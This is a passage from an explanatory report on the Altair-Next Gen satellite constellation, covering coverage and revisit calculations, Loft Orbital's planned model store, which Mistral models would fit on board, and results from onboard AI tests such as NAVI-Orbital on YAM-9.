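A faster relay would weaken the case for onboard analysis. If a satellite could send 500 megabits per second at any time, the whole scene would reach the ground in less than three minutes, and a computer there could run a larger model on it. Such links are becoming available. Starcloud has chosen Starlink's lasers for its planned data centers. Viasat has arranged to test a relay on a Loft Orbital satellite in the Ka band, a higher range of radio frequencies that can carry more data, according to BroadcastPro ME's *Viasat teams up with Loft Orbital for real time space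 relay service*. Onboard analysis would still reduce transmission costs, but it would save only a few minutes.

Neither Orbitworks nor Loft Orbital appears to have named the relay for Altair-Next Gen. IDRS is the most likely choice. Lasserre gave Inmarsat's satellites as his example when he described how alerts reach the ground. Loft Orbital's guide says the company already flies relay antennas for "always-on connectivity", a phrase the September release also uses. BlackSky, the consortium's supplier of optical satellites, has chosen IDRS (Via Satellite, 2023).

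### What "connected" means

"Connected" in Amir's headline could mean that each satellite can communicate with the ground at any time, that one can direct another to a target, or that several work on a single calculation.

The evidence for a constant link to the ground is strong. It is what "always-on" means in Loft Orbital's guide, and the hardware exists.

The companies also plan for satellites to direct one another, which engineers call tipping and cueing. A satellite with a wide but coarse view finds a possible ship and "tips off" the system, which then "cues" a satellite with a sharper camera to look closer. In the interview reproduced by ISS Tracker, Alex Greenberg, Loft Orbital's chief operating officer, said applications on Altair would do this. Lasserre gave Kratos other examples, such as a forward-looking sensor that spots cloud so the system can plan around it. Altair satellites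 cannot have tested this coordination yet, because only one is in orbit.

ISS Tracker also lists "inter-satellite links" among Altair's equipment. Addvalue uses this term for messages that pass through the geostationary relay too, so it may not mean that neighbouring satellites communicate directly by laser or radio. A cue could instead travel from one satellite through the relay to the ground, then back through the relay to another satellite. The two trips through the relay would take one to three seconds in total.

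The second satellite needs much longer to arrive. If it is ten minutes behind the first, a ship sailing at 12 knots (22 km/h) will move 3.7 km before it arrives. Designers can shorten the wait by flying different sensors close together. The satellite reference site eoPortal describes a planned constellation of eight radar and eight optical satellites that would fly in pairs, partly so that one could cue the other. The Altair consortium has not published a formation for its satellites.

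According to Loft Orbital's guide, the aim is "not to turn satellites into data centers", and the companies have published no plan for the satellites to share one computing job. The relay would be far too slow for that. It would carry 650 kilobits per second, and a 400-gigabit link between servers in an AI data center is about 600,000 times faster. Direct laser links could narrow the gap, but Lasserre told Kratos that Loft Orbital's satellites have at most 500 W for everything on board.

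### Would a satellite always be close?

Lasserre told Kratos that a wildfire alert within seconds is pointless if the next satellite comes hours or days later.

The companies are relying on the size of the fleet, which Hoban calls "a threshold" for permanent observation. The release doesn't define how "close" a satellite would always be to an event, but one can work out from geometry what fifty satellites can cover.

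From the ground, a satellite's elevation is its angle above the horizon. At low elevations, the satellite looks through a long, slanting path of air, and mountains or buildings can block its view. The area from which a satellite appears at or above a given elevation ε is a circle on the Earth's surface. Its radius, measured as an angle at the Earth's centre, is

λ = arccos[(R / r) cos ε] − ε

Here R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and r is the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre (6,871 km, assuming a height of 500 km). The circle covers (1 − cos λ) / 2 of the Earth's surface.

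For an elevation of 30 degrees, λ is 6.6 degrees, or about 730 km on the ground. One satellite then covers 0.33% of the Earth. With fifty satellites, an average of 0.17 are in view, so a typical place has none above 30 degrees at least 83% of the time. Continuous coverage would take at least 300 satellites, and more in practice, because circles can't cover a sphere without overlapping.

Counting satellites down to the horizon increases the radius to about 2,450 km, the share of the Earth's surface to 3.6% and the average number in view to 1.8. By this measure, the companies' claim is roughly right, and a place would usually have a satellite above its horizon. But a satellite on the horizon is about 2,500 km away and too low in the sky to take a useful picture of a ship, and it may not come any closer on that pass.

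These are global averages, and they depend on the choice of orbit. Many Earth-observation satellites fly in sun-synchronous orbits, which run close to the poles and cross each place at the same local time every day. Satellites in these orbits are closest together near the poles and farthest apart near the equator, where the average of 0.17 falls to about 0.11. Capella Space also uses orbits that stay away from the poles and so pass more often over middle latitudes. A mixture could suit Orbitworks, which has government customers in France and the Emirates. The orbits for the fifty satellites do not appear to be public.

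### How often a satellite would pass

A fleet of this size can't watch a place continuously, so the revisit time matters more. Orbitworks gave The National a revisit time of three hours for ten satellites, which means eight pictures of a place a day, or 0.8 per satellite. At the same rate, fifty satellites would take forty pictures a day, or one every 36 minutes. Orbitworks doesn't appear to have published a figure for fifty.

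Other operators' figures vary widely. Satellogic, an Earth-observation company, lists up to eight revisits a day with 40 satellites and up to twelve with 60. But eoPortal lists a revisit time of 1.2 hours, or twenty images a day, for a fleet of 26 Satellogic satellites. The Japanese radar company iQPS hopes to observe almost any place every ten minutes on average with 36 satellites, according to Trachtman.

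The table below applies each of these rates to fifty satellites and adds two geometric estimates, which assume evenly spread orbits at 500 km. All rows assume that every satellite carries the same sensor.

| Basis | Looks per satellite per day | Average gap with fifty satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Satellogic's own list | 0.2 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Geometry, camera tilts up to 30° from vertical | 0.7 | 41 minutes |
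| eoPortal's figure for 26 satellites | 0.77 | 37 minutes |
| Orbitworks' figure for ten satellites | 0.8 | 36 minutes |
| Geometry, satellite at least 30° above the horizon | 1.75 | 16 minutes |
| iQPS's aim for 36 radar satellites | 4 | 7 minutes |

Much of the difference comes from how far a satellite can tilt. A satellite that appears 30 degrees above the horizon to someone on the ground must point its camera 53 degrees away from vertical to see that place, which stretches and blurs the image. Operators may also count night passes or quote a favourable latitude. The iQPS figure requires more than twice as many looks per satellite as the generous geometric estimate allows, so probably either its satellites look closer to the horizon or the company counts looks differently.

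Orbitworks' three-hour figure is plausible if it includes passes at night, the cameras tilt a little more than 30 degrees, and the satellites are well spread out. Ten satellites in one sun-synchronous plane would all pass a given place at about the same two times of day and leave it unobserved for much of the time between. Observing it at even three-hour intervals would take at least four planes. A shared rocket usually releases its satellites into a single orbit, so Orbitworks would have to book several launches or let the orbits drift apart over months.

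### Sensor groups, cloud and darkness

The fifty satellites won't all be able to do the same job because their sensors differ. The companies have not published how many would carry each type of sensor.

Suppose twenty of the satellites have sharp optical cameras, fifteen have radar and fifteen have other instruments. At 0.8 looks per satellite per day, the optical group passes a place sixteen times a day. About half of these passes are at night. Cloud covers the ground about half the time, according to Lasserre, which leaves about four usable pictures a day. These may come close together, because a cloudy sky is often still cloudy an hour later.

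The radar group would pass once every two hours and could work at night and through cloud. A ship at 12 knots sails 44 km between passes. Radar can detect a ship's hull and estimate its length, but it can't read the name on the bow, so the coast guard may still need to wait for a camera to pass in daylight and clear weather.

Other sensors could fill some of the gaps. A radio-frequency receiver can detect a ship's radar through cloud and at night, if the crew has left it on, and a thermal camera can spot a fire in the dark. The first ten satellites each carry several sensors, which helps because all the instruments pass over a site together. Dividing the later satellites into specialised groups allows better instruments but makes each kind of observation less frequent.

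### Which delay each improvement removes

A rough calculation for the ship separates the effect of onboard AI from that of a larger fleet. At Orbitworks' rate of 0.8 looks per satellite per day, and assuming evenly spaced passes, the average wait for a satellite is half the gap between passes, or 90 minutes with ten satellites and 18 minutes with fifty. The calculation assumes that conventional delivery takes 75 minutes, made up of 40 minutes until a ground station comes into view, about three for the download and about half an hour for processing and checking. It assumes that onboard analysis with a relay takes one minute.

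| Average time until the alert | Analysis on the ground | Analysis on board |
|---|---|---|
| Ten satellites | 2 hours 45 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| Fifty satellites | 1 hour 33 minutes | 19 minutes |

Under these assumptions, adding AI and a relay to ten satellites helps about as much as adding forty satellites that have neither. Onboard AI removes the delay after a satellite takes an image, when the data wait for a ground station, a computer and an analyst. Only more satellites, or satellites that each observe a wider area, can shorten the delay before the image is taken.

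The delay after the image matters a lot for a moving target. In 75 minutes, a ship at 12 knots can travel 28 km, so a patrol aircraft would have to search a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres around the reported position. In one minute, the ship moves less than 400 metres. The delay matters much less to an insurer assessing flood damage, another use Orbitworks has proposed, because the damage stays in place.

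Faster delivery matters less when satellites pass less often. At Satellogic's rate of 0.2 looks per satellite per day, the average wait is 72 minutes with fifty satellites and six hours with ten. The fleet will also take years to grow. At Orbitworks' rate, Altair-1 alone would provide one look every 30 hours, for an average wait of 15 hours. Saving 74 minutes on delivery would then make little difference to how soon the coast guard learns of the ship.

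## The "LLM store": choosing and running models on shared satellites

In the coast guard example, a model on the satellite finds the ship. The companies want customers to choose that model from an application store. According to Hoban, users would pick models from several providers and run them on satellites that other customers use at the same time. The coast guard could use a ship detector from Loft Orbital, buy one from another company or bring its own.

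Loft Orbital calls this the Loft Mission Store in its customer guide. The company would stock it with its own applications for maritime surveillance and for detecting wildfires and interference with satellite navigation, and governments and partners would add theirs. The store would also offer "event streams", feeds of alerts from an application that someone else runs. A coast guard could subscribe to a feed of suspicious ships without running a model itself.

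Loft Orbital has run other organisations' software in orbit for several years, but the store didn't appear to be open by late November 2026.

### From shared hardware to shared software

Loft Orbital began by flying customers' instruments. Engineers traditionally design a satellite around its instrument, which takes years. Loft Orbital instead buys identical satellite bodies in bulk, keeps them in stock and puts a standard layer of hardware and software between the body and whatever it carries, according to its company profile on the French space agency's website (Loft Orbital, 2024). The hardware part is an adapter called Hub, and the company operates its mixed fleet with control software called Cockpit, according to Space Odyssey Hub's *Loft Orbital*. Several customers can share a satellite because each customer's payload only has to fit Loft Orbital's interface.

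The next step was to do without the customer's hardware. "We're not flying any hardware for our customers," Greenberg said in Kratos' *Loft Orbital Brings Software Developers to Space with Virtual Satellite Missions*. Loft Orbital calls this a virtual mission, and Microsoft, a partner in the work, called it "virtual payloads". *YAM-6* (Pulcini-Baldwin, 2023) defined a virtual mission as a customer's application that runs on Loft Orbital's satellites and uses the sensors and computers already there. The YAM-6 satellite, the company's first built for this purpose, carries a colour camera, a hyperspectral imager, a programmable radio receiver, a relay link and several kinds of processor.

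This saves the customer the cost of a satellite and the wait for a launch, and the customer can correct or replace the program later. But the sensors stay as they were at launch, so no application can enable an optical camera to image the ground through cloud.

In a virtual mission, the organisation that writes the software usually also uses it. A store separates these roles, so a small company could write a detector once and sell it to ten coast guards. Such sales require arrangements for payment, liability and secrecy that a contract between Loft Orbital and a single customer can leave out.

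### How a model gets into orbit

The store would probably work like Loft Orbital's *Virtual Missions*, which begins with a service level agreement, a contract that specifies the service and the schedule. Loft Orbital's staff then help the customer choose suitable satellites and sensors for the task.

The developer trains the model on the ground and writes an application around it. Loft Orbital provides a software kit with standard commands, so the developer can have the application request an image without knowing how a particular camera works. The developer packs everything into a container, which bundles a program with the software libraries it needs so it runs the same way on different computers. A cloud service called Ultimate Edge reproduces the satellite's software environment for this work.

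Next, the developer runs the container on a virtual test bench that imitates the satellite's hardware and software. Loft Orbital independently repeats the checks before it approves the application for flight. This protects other users, since a faulty program could fill the shared memory or drain the battery.

Loft Orbital then uploads the application to one or more satellites and makes sure it works there. After that, the customer can order observations through Cockpit in a web browser or connect Cockpit to its own systems. Results come down through a ground station or, if they are small and urgent, through the relay.

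While the application runs, it shares the satellite with others, and the hardest thing to share is where the satellite points. If the coast guard wants a picture of a shipping lane and a fire service wants one of a forest 800 km away during the same pass, one of them may have to wait. Programs that analyse the same picture don't have this conflict, so a ship detector and an oil-spill detector could both use it.

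Electricity is also limited. A Jetson Orin module running continuously at its highest setting of 60 W would use 24% of the Arrow 150's average payload power. According to Loft Orbital's guide, the company schedules AI work and slows it when the satellite needs the power for other things. In the Kratos podcast, Lasserre compared the problem across a whole fleet to the way Uber assigns drivers, which machine learning handles better than fixed rules.

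Loft Orbital doesn't appear to have published which customer gets priority when two orders conflict. A fire service would want to know whether a defence ministry could take over the satellite during fire season.

### How customers' programs and data stay apart

Containers partly separate the programs on a computer. Each container has its own files, and the operator can limit its memory and processor time. But containers on one computer share the core of the operating system, and a flaw there can let one program read another's data. Cloud companies often give customers who don't trust each other separate virtual machines, each with its own operating system, which takes more memory. Loft Orbital could go further and assign sensitive customers their own processors, since its guide mentions onboard computers with four nodes, but it hasn't said whether it does.

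According to the public description, applications run in a "secure" environment under "clear security, resource, and sovereignty controls", and customers can have their results delivered to their own cloud systems. Loft Orbital has not explained what the controls are, who holds the encryption keys or whether its staff can read a customer's images, and it has not mentioned an independent audit.

A customer's orders can reveal sensitive information even without the images. For example, the operator needs to know which ports a navy is watching in order to point the satellites. Developers also have a secret to protect, because a copy of their model is stored on someone else's computer.

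Lasserre told Kratos that Loft Orbital follows the "shared responsibility model" of cloud computing, in which the company is responsible for the infrastructure and whoever operates a mission is responsible for its output. This division is clear enough when the customer wrote the software. But if a detector that a coast guard bought in the store misses a smuggler, it is unclear whether the coast guard or the developer is responsible.

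### Which kinds of model the satellites could use

Most of the uses the companies list don't need language models, despite the name "LLM store" in Amir's headline, and a text-only model couldn't process images.

An image detector such as YOLO lists the objects it finds, but it recognises only the kinds it was trained on. A small detector with a few million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, would be enough for the coast guard's first alert.

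A vision-language model adds an image encoder, which converts a picture into a form that a language model can process together with text. The coast guard could ask it whether two ships lie side by side, perhaps to transfer cargo, even if nobody has trained a detector for that. The model needs roughly a thousand times as many parameters for this flexibility, and it can give a fluent answer that is wrong. Loft Orbital and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have run such a model in orbit, and the next section covers the results.

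A text-only LLM could turn "Watch these sea lanes for dark ships" into coordinates, a choice of sensors and a schedule. It could also write a short report from a detector's list of ships. But people on the ground give the instruction and read the report, so a larger computer there can usually do both jobs better. Running the LLM on board makes sense mainly when the satellite has to change its plan without waiting for the ground.

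Such changes of plan don't always need a language model either. Kratos gives the example of an application that detects a wildfire and makes the satellite keep tracking it without contacting the ground. A detector and a few rules could do this.

Radar and hyperspectral data pose a further difficulty because general vision-language models learn mostly from ordinary pictures. A radar image of a harbour looks very different from a photograph of one. Lasserre told Kratos that few developers train models on several kinds of sensor data together, and that Loft Orbital increasingly uses such models.

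"Model store" would therefore be a better name than "LLM store". The companies' own term, "application store", is better still because it also covers the software around the model, which requests the image, compares the ships with AIS reports and sends the alert.

### What Mistral would supply

Gulf Industry's *Marlan Space, Loft Orbital to invest $1bn on Altair-Next Gen* reprints the release's sentence on Mistral's role. Mistral's models are meant to run on board, next to the sensors, so the constellation can "reason about what it observes" and take orders in natural language. The models are also meant to power services in the store.

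The sentence doesn't specify a model or a date. The plan for "several providers" implies that Mistral won't be the only supplier. To reason about images, the satellites would need a Mistral model that accepts images, as many of the company's recent ones do.

Mistral already had a partnership with Airbus, announced in May 2026, that includes exploring AI models on board spacecraft and aircraft (Airbus, 2026). Airbus also makes the Arrow satellite body from which Longbow derives, but neither Airbus nor Mistral has publicly linked the partnership to Altair-Next Gen.

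### Open source, open weights and proprietary models

Developers release AI models with different degrees of openness. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the parameters, also called weights, private and usually sells access through its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the weights, under a licence that may restrict their use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, considers an AI model open source only if the developer releases the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar system. Anyone must also be free to use, change and share the model.

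Mistral's small models come close to meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced models with 3, 8, 14 and 675 billion parameters under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Mistral described this as "open-sourcing", but it hasn't published the training data in the detail the definition asks for, so "open-weight" is more accurate.

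Mistral AI's other models have various licences. Its website lists Small 4 under Apache 2.0 and Medium 3.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, another permissive open-source licence. OCR 4.1, which extracts text from documents, is labelled "Premier", the company's term for commercial models. Mistral AI published the weights of its largest model in October 2026, according to its *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*.

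The models most likely to run in orbit are Mistral's smallest, called Ministral, which it designed for devices with limited computing power. Their licence lets Loft Orbital put them on a satellite without asking Mistral. Mistral's membership in the consortium is therefore useful only if it provides more than anyone can download, such as a model adapted to radar images or one it hasn't released.

A developer selling a proprietary model through the store would have to trust Loft Orbital with the weights, because the model would run on the satellite instead of the developer's own servers. Developers of open-weight models have already published their weights, which may be one reason to expect many of these models in the store.

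### Which models would fit

The size of a model follows from the number of its parameters and the number of bits that store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Engineers can round the parameters to 4 bits, a step called quantization, which makes the file a quarter as large but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 3 billion parameters then takes up 1.5 gigabytes (GB), or 12 gigabits. Uploading it at 10 megabits per second takes 20 minutes. Because a pass over a ground station lasts less than 12 minutes, the upload needs at least two passes.

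The table applies the same calculation to a small detector and to Mistral's models. The upload times assume unbroken contact at 10 megabits per second. Real files are somewhat larger because engineers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

| Model | Parameters | Licence | Size at 4 bits | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image detector | 3 million | varies | 1.5 MB | 1.2 seconds |
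| Ministral 3 3B | 3.8 billion | Apache 2.0 | 1.9 GB | 25 minutes |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 billion | Apache 2.0 | 4 GB | 53 minutes |
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | Apache 2.0 | 7 GB | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 | 338 GB | 3 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | open weights | 500 GB | 4.6 days |

The smallest Ministral has 3.8 billion parameters, 3.4 billion in its language model and 0.4 billion in its image encoder, according to Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*.

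Uploading Mistral Large 4 would take 4.6 days of contact, or more than 550 passes. A satellite that passes a polar station fifteen times a day would need at least 37 days, and the link couldn't carry any other uploads during that time.

The upload speed is an assumption because Loft Orbital doesn't appear to have published its own. Operators often design a satellite's uplink for short commands and make it much slower than the downlink. Lasserre told Kratos that uploading a model of a few gigabytes would probably take longer than creating it. He was surely exaggerating, but the remark suggests a speed well below 10 megabits per second. At 256 kilobits per second, a 1.5 GB model would take 13 hours of contact, or at least 65 passes. The geostationary relay would take about five hours if it carried 650 kilobits per second in that direction too.

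Engineers can avoid most of this by loading large models before launch. Later they can upload an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that specialises a model for a new task. An adapter with 20 million parameters at 16 bits is 40 MB and takes 32 seconds to upload at 10 megabits per second. Customers may then choose between a few large models already on board, each with many adapters, and a wide range of small detectors that Loft Orbital can upload in seconds.

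Once on board, a model also has to fit in the processor's memory. YAM-9, Loft Orbital's test satellite for AI, carries an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, according to ChatAI's *AI-Powered Satellite Finds Targets on Its Own in First-Ever Orbital Breakthrough*. Nvidia sells this module with 32 or 64 GB of memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share. Altair's processors could be different, since Orbitworks hasn't said which ones it will use.

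A running model needs more memory than its file size, because the image, the question and intermediate results also take up memory. Mistral says the quantized 3-billion-parameter model needs less than 8 GB. A 64 GB module could therefore keep several such models ready for different customers, but they would have to take turns on the processor or run more slowly.

Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 (14B)* lists 24 GB of memory for the 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and 93 GB at 16 bits. These figures probably allow for very long inputs, since the weights take up only 7 and 28 GB. The 4-bit version should fit on the satellite, especially if customers ask short questions about one image at a time.

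Mistral Large 4 is far too big for one of Loft Orbital's satellites. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, the model uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time, which reduces computing. But the ones it uses change from one piece of text to the next, so the satellite would need to keep them all in memory. Storing the model's 500 GB would take at least eight 64 GB modules. At 60 W each, they would draw 480 W, nearly all of the 500 W that Lasserre gives as the maximum for everything on the satellite. Even the Nvidia H100 on Starcloud-1 has only 80 GB of memory.

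The satellites could therefore run image detectors easily and small vision-language models with some care. Customers who want the most capable models would have to run them on the ground, using images the satellite has sent down. Loft Orbital's guide describes the same split, with "lightweight" agents on board and heavier processing on the ground.

### A market or a catalogue

To be a market rather than a catalogue of what Loft Orbital and its partners have chosen to offer, the LLM store would have to let outside developers sell to customers they don't already know, at prices buyers can compare and under rules published in advance.

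The strongest evidence for the plan is that outside developers already use Loft Orbital's satellites. According to Pulcini-Baldwin, Agenium Space was using its software to detect ships from one of them by November 2023. Loft Orbital reports on its website that the defence company Helsing has analysed radio signals on board YAM-6, and that the American company SSCI has tested its software on YAM-3 for the US Space Development Agency. Little Place Labs is preparing a maritime application with US Air Force funding. Loft Orbital also has a contract with SmartSat CRC, an Australian research centre, for an application that uses hyperspectral data to tell smoke from cloud and fog. Loft Orbital has announced that JPL agreed to test its own AI software on the company's satellites, in flights that were due to begin in June 2026 and continue through 2028.

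These organisations use the infrastructure, and much of their work is publicly funded demonstrations. None appears to have sold an application to another customer through Loft Orbital. In February 2026, the company set up a business unit to build a network of AI partners for the marketplace, which suggests it still had to recruit many sellers.

No prices are public for virtual missions or the store. The guide mentions subscriptions and says developers could earn money from applications without owning hardware, but it gives no commission or revenue share.

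By a rough calculation, almost all the value of an application in the store would come from the sensors, their position and the speed of the alert. If each satellite costs $20 million (the planned budget divided by fifty) and works for eight years, it has to earn about $285 for every hour in orbit to recover the investment. On the ground, Mistral charges $0.10 per million tokens (fragments of words) for its smallest Ministral, according to Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 (3B)*. At that price, an hour of output from the same model on the satellite, at 100 tokens a second, would be worth less than four cents.

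Loft Orbital tests every application before flight and describes the future store as "curated", which means the company will decide what goes in. It hasn't published its admission criteria, how long a review takes or the grounds for removing an application. Apple, by comparison, publishes its review guidelines and commission for the iPhone's App Store.

Clear rules matter more here because Loft Orbital would also compete with developers. A developer with a better ship detector would need Loft Orbital's approval to sell it alongside the company's own maritime application, and would then depend on the company to schedule both on the same satellites.

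The store is also late, or nearly late. Loft Orbital promised in its guide to introduce it "within the year", together with the launch of its first AI constellation. Altair-1 launched in October 2026, but in late November the company still described the store in the future tense on its website.

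## How well AI models on satellites work so far

Loft Orbital has flown one kind of model that the store could offer. In April 2026, its test satellite YAM-9 ran a vision-language model that took instructions in plain English and described new images. Hoban calls the demonstration a "world first", and it is the best-known evidence that the plan for Altair-Next Gen can work.

### The demonstration on YAM-9

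Loft Orbital launched YAM-9 in autumn 2025 to prepare for its AI projects, according to *A satellite just learned to find things on its own* (Fernholz, 2026). The satellite's Jetson AGX Orin processor ran a model from Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's family of small open-weight models. The smallest Gemma 3 model that accepts images has 4 billion parameters, about as many as Mistral's smallest Ministral. NASA's JPL wrote NAVI-Orbital, the software around the model, and engineers trimmed it to fit the satellite's memory.

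NAVI-Orbital has three parts, which its developers call agents. One coordinates the work, one classifies and summarises each image, and one answers an operator's questions about the results. The operator can search for something new by editing the written instruction and uploading it. On a conventional satellite, engineers would have to write new commands, check the onboard software again and upload new program files.

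The developers first tested the system on the ground. The model had to sort 7,960 pictures from AID, a public collection of aerial images, into categories such as beach, mountain or residential area. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) reports an accuracy of 88.16%. The developers then used a "flatsat", a copy of a satellite's electronics spread out on a laboratory bench.

On 16 April 2026 the model processed new images in orbit. They came straight from YAM-9's camera without the usual corrections, and the model had not been trained on pictures from that camera. Fernholz reports that it identified infrastructure around railway hubs, for example, when researchers asked it to.

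There is very little evidence from orbit, though. JPL and Loft Orbital had made only two live captures when ScienceAlert's *In a first for science this AI satellite can identify* covered the test. Even a model that is wrong half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting two images right. The researchers described the test as a "feasibility result" and had not tried giving the system instructions written to mislead it. Neither Fernholz nor ScienceAlert reports how long the model took per image.

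Naming the type of scene is also easier than finding a dark ship. A model can correctly label a picture "harbour" and still miss the vessel the coast guard is looking for. The 88% figure therefore doesn't indicate how well Altair satellites would detect ships or fires.

Loft Orbital's *From One Satellite to Constellations* (2026) calls the vision-language model the first *reported* one of its kind, which is safer than calling it a "world first." Kepler Communications declined to tell Fernholz whether it had run such models, citing confidentiality agreements. Planet Labs told him that it was using Jetson Orin processors for simpler object detection and was researching vision-language models.

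### Other tests in orbit

In July 2025, NASA JPL had a CubeSat called CogniSAT-6 choose where to point its own camera. *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes the method, called Dynamic Targeting. The satellite tilted forward and photographed the ground ahead. An AI program on board found the clouds in the image, and planning software chose a clear spot. The satellite then tilted back and photographed that spot, completing the sequence in less than 90 seconds without human involvement.

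From a height of 500 km, a camera tilted 45 degrees forward points at ground roughly 500 km ahead. The satellite moves over the ground at about 7 km per second, so it has about 70 seconds before it is directly above that spot. A relay as slow as the one Altair would probably use could not send a full picture to a controller in that time, so the satellite has to choose by itself.

CogniSAT-6 used AI for the simple task of telling cloud from ground, and the satellite acted on the result. The model on YAM-9 did the harder job of describing a scene, but no published account mentions its answers changing where the satellite pointed. The companies promise satellites that can both describe a scene and act on the description.

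JPL now wants to try tipping and cueing across many spacecraft. NASA's *FAME* describes a project to connect dozens of satellites belonging to companies and space agencies and automatically divide observation requests among them. *Multi-Asset New Observing Systems Flight Demonstration* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned flight test with Open Cosmos, Ubotica and SkyServe. JPL's agreement with Loft Orbital is part of the same project. In June 2026 Loft Orbital announced that one observation would trigger the next "without ground intervention". No results from its FAME flights appear to be public yet, so there is less evidence for this coordination than for a single satellite that points itself.

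Other teams have tested parts of the process. Engineers train a geospatial foundation model on many satellite images and then adapt it to different tasks. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports that one such model ran on IMAGIN-e, a computer on the International Space Station, and gave the same outputs as on the ground. A power fault had disabled the camera, so the team had to upload old images for the model to analyse. The test therefore showed that the computer and software worked in space, but not how the model would handle new images.

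*Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (Joukhadar, 2026) describes retraining a model in orbit. SpIRIT, a small satellite, carried a cloud detector trained on Earth with data that looked different from the pictures the satellite's own camera took. The satellite sent down small amounts of data about its images, the team sent back a limited number of labels, and the onboard computer used them to adjust the model. The team then compared the old and new versions on the same images.

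A text-only model can also be useful in orbit for maintenance. According to Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma*, the company Satlyt put a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma on a satellite to diagnose software errors. In two test cases, the model shortened the error report from about 1,320 bytes to 470, which saves only about a hundredth of a second of transmission time at 650 kilobits per second. Diagnosing errors on board could be more valuable if it helped a satellite recover before its next contact with engineers.

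Loft Orbital has a longer record. In June 2026 it counted more than 13 AI and software missions, but it doesn't appear to have published error rates for them, including for the ship detector that Agenium Space was running by 2023. That detector is the closest of these missions to the first use planned for Altair-Next Gen.

### How long a model takes to answer

*SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) reports unusually detailed timings, but they were measured on a computer on the ground. The researchers connected an image detector to a language model on a commercial circuit board with eight small processor cores and an AI accelerator. An operator asked a question, the detector searched a picture for aircraft, and the language model wrote up the findings.

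The team repeated the test 20 times with the same picture. The detector needed 0.86 seconds on average, but the complete written answer took 29.4 seconds, and its first word appeared after 16.2 seconds. With two pictures, the complete answer took 61 seconds. The researchers advise any service that needs a quick response to use the detector's output directly and leave the written summary for later.

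A 29-second delay hardly matters to the coast guard, because a ship at 12 knots moves about 180 metres in that time. But the satellite travels about 200 km over the ground, so a slow answer could use up much of the 70 seconds available for pointing the camera at something ahead.

Better hardware can shorten the delay considerably. In ground tests on a Jetson Orin, a compact version of Gemma analysed satellite images in under two seconds each, using about 15 W. An alert within seconds is therefore realistic for a detector, and probably for a small vision-language model that gives short answers.

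*SAT-Edge-Agent* also does not test how the alert's coordinates would be calculated in orbit. They came from information supplied with the test pictures, whereas a satellite has to work them out from its own position and the direction of its camera. From a height of 500 km, a pointing error of a tenth of a degree shifts the reported position by almost 900 metres.

The table separates what happened in orbit from what happened on the ground.

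| Test | Where | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVI-Orbital, benchmark | ground | 7,960 aerial pictures | 88.16% correct |
| NAVI-Orbital, flight | orbit | two live captures at the time of ScienceAlert's report | worked, accuracy unknown |
| Dynamic Targeting | orbit | live | chose a cloud-free target in under 90 seconds |
| Geospatial foundation model | orbit | uploaded from the ground | same outputs as on the ground |
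| SpIRIT | orbit | live | adapted its cloud detector on board |
| SAT-Edge-Agent | ground, commercial board | one picture, 20 runs | detector 0.86 seconds, written answer 29.4 seconds |

### What the user loses without the image

Suppose an Altair satellite reports, with 93% confidence, a ship without a tracking signal, but doesn't send the image. The coast guard can't tell whether the model found a ship, an oil platform or a patch of breaking waves, and it can't go back to the image the next day to look for an oil slick. Engineers can't use the image to improve the model either.

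*Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) proposes a system that would send only a target's coordinates, the confidence level and the time. This saves the most data but makes the user completely dependent on the detector.

How much that matters depends on the target. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (2026) considers a service that maps burnt areas for Italy's IRIDE satellite programme. If a map contains a mistake, another satellite can photograph the burn scar days later. But a smuggler's ship will have moved on by then, and the discarded image may have been the only evidence of where it was.

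The simplest remedy is to attach a crop, a small piece of the image around the target. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (2026) describes onboard processing that can send selected regions of an image as well as detections and masks, which trace an object's outline. An uncompressed black-and-white crop of 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 65 kilobytes, which a relay with only 650 kilobits per second could send in 0.8 seconds. The coast guard could therefore receive an alert and a picture of the ship at almost the same time.

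Lasserre told Kratos that Loft Orbital would start by sending alerts together with small, low-quality pictures. He said many people in the industry were reluctant to trust a distant model without seeing the image, and compared them to navies that kept sails on their steamships for decades as a backup.

A confidence score also helps, because the user can look at the most certain alerts first or ignore those below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms, but the detector misses more real ships. However, users can take a confidence of 93% to mean that 93 out of 100 such alerts are right only if engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes, preferably with images from the same camera.

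A satellite can properly analyze an image a second time as long as it still has the image stored. One terabyte of storage would hold 100 scenes of 10 gigabytes each, so a satellite adding 20 scenes a day would fill it in five days. It would then have to delete the oldest scenes, unless someone had asked for them or it had sent them to the ground. Loft Orbital doesn't appear to have said how long Altair satellites will keep their images.

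With a system like NAVI-Orbital, the operator can also ask questions about a picture that is still on the satellite. But the answers come from the same model that may have made the mistake, so they are not an independent check.

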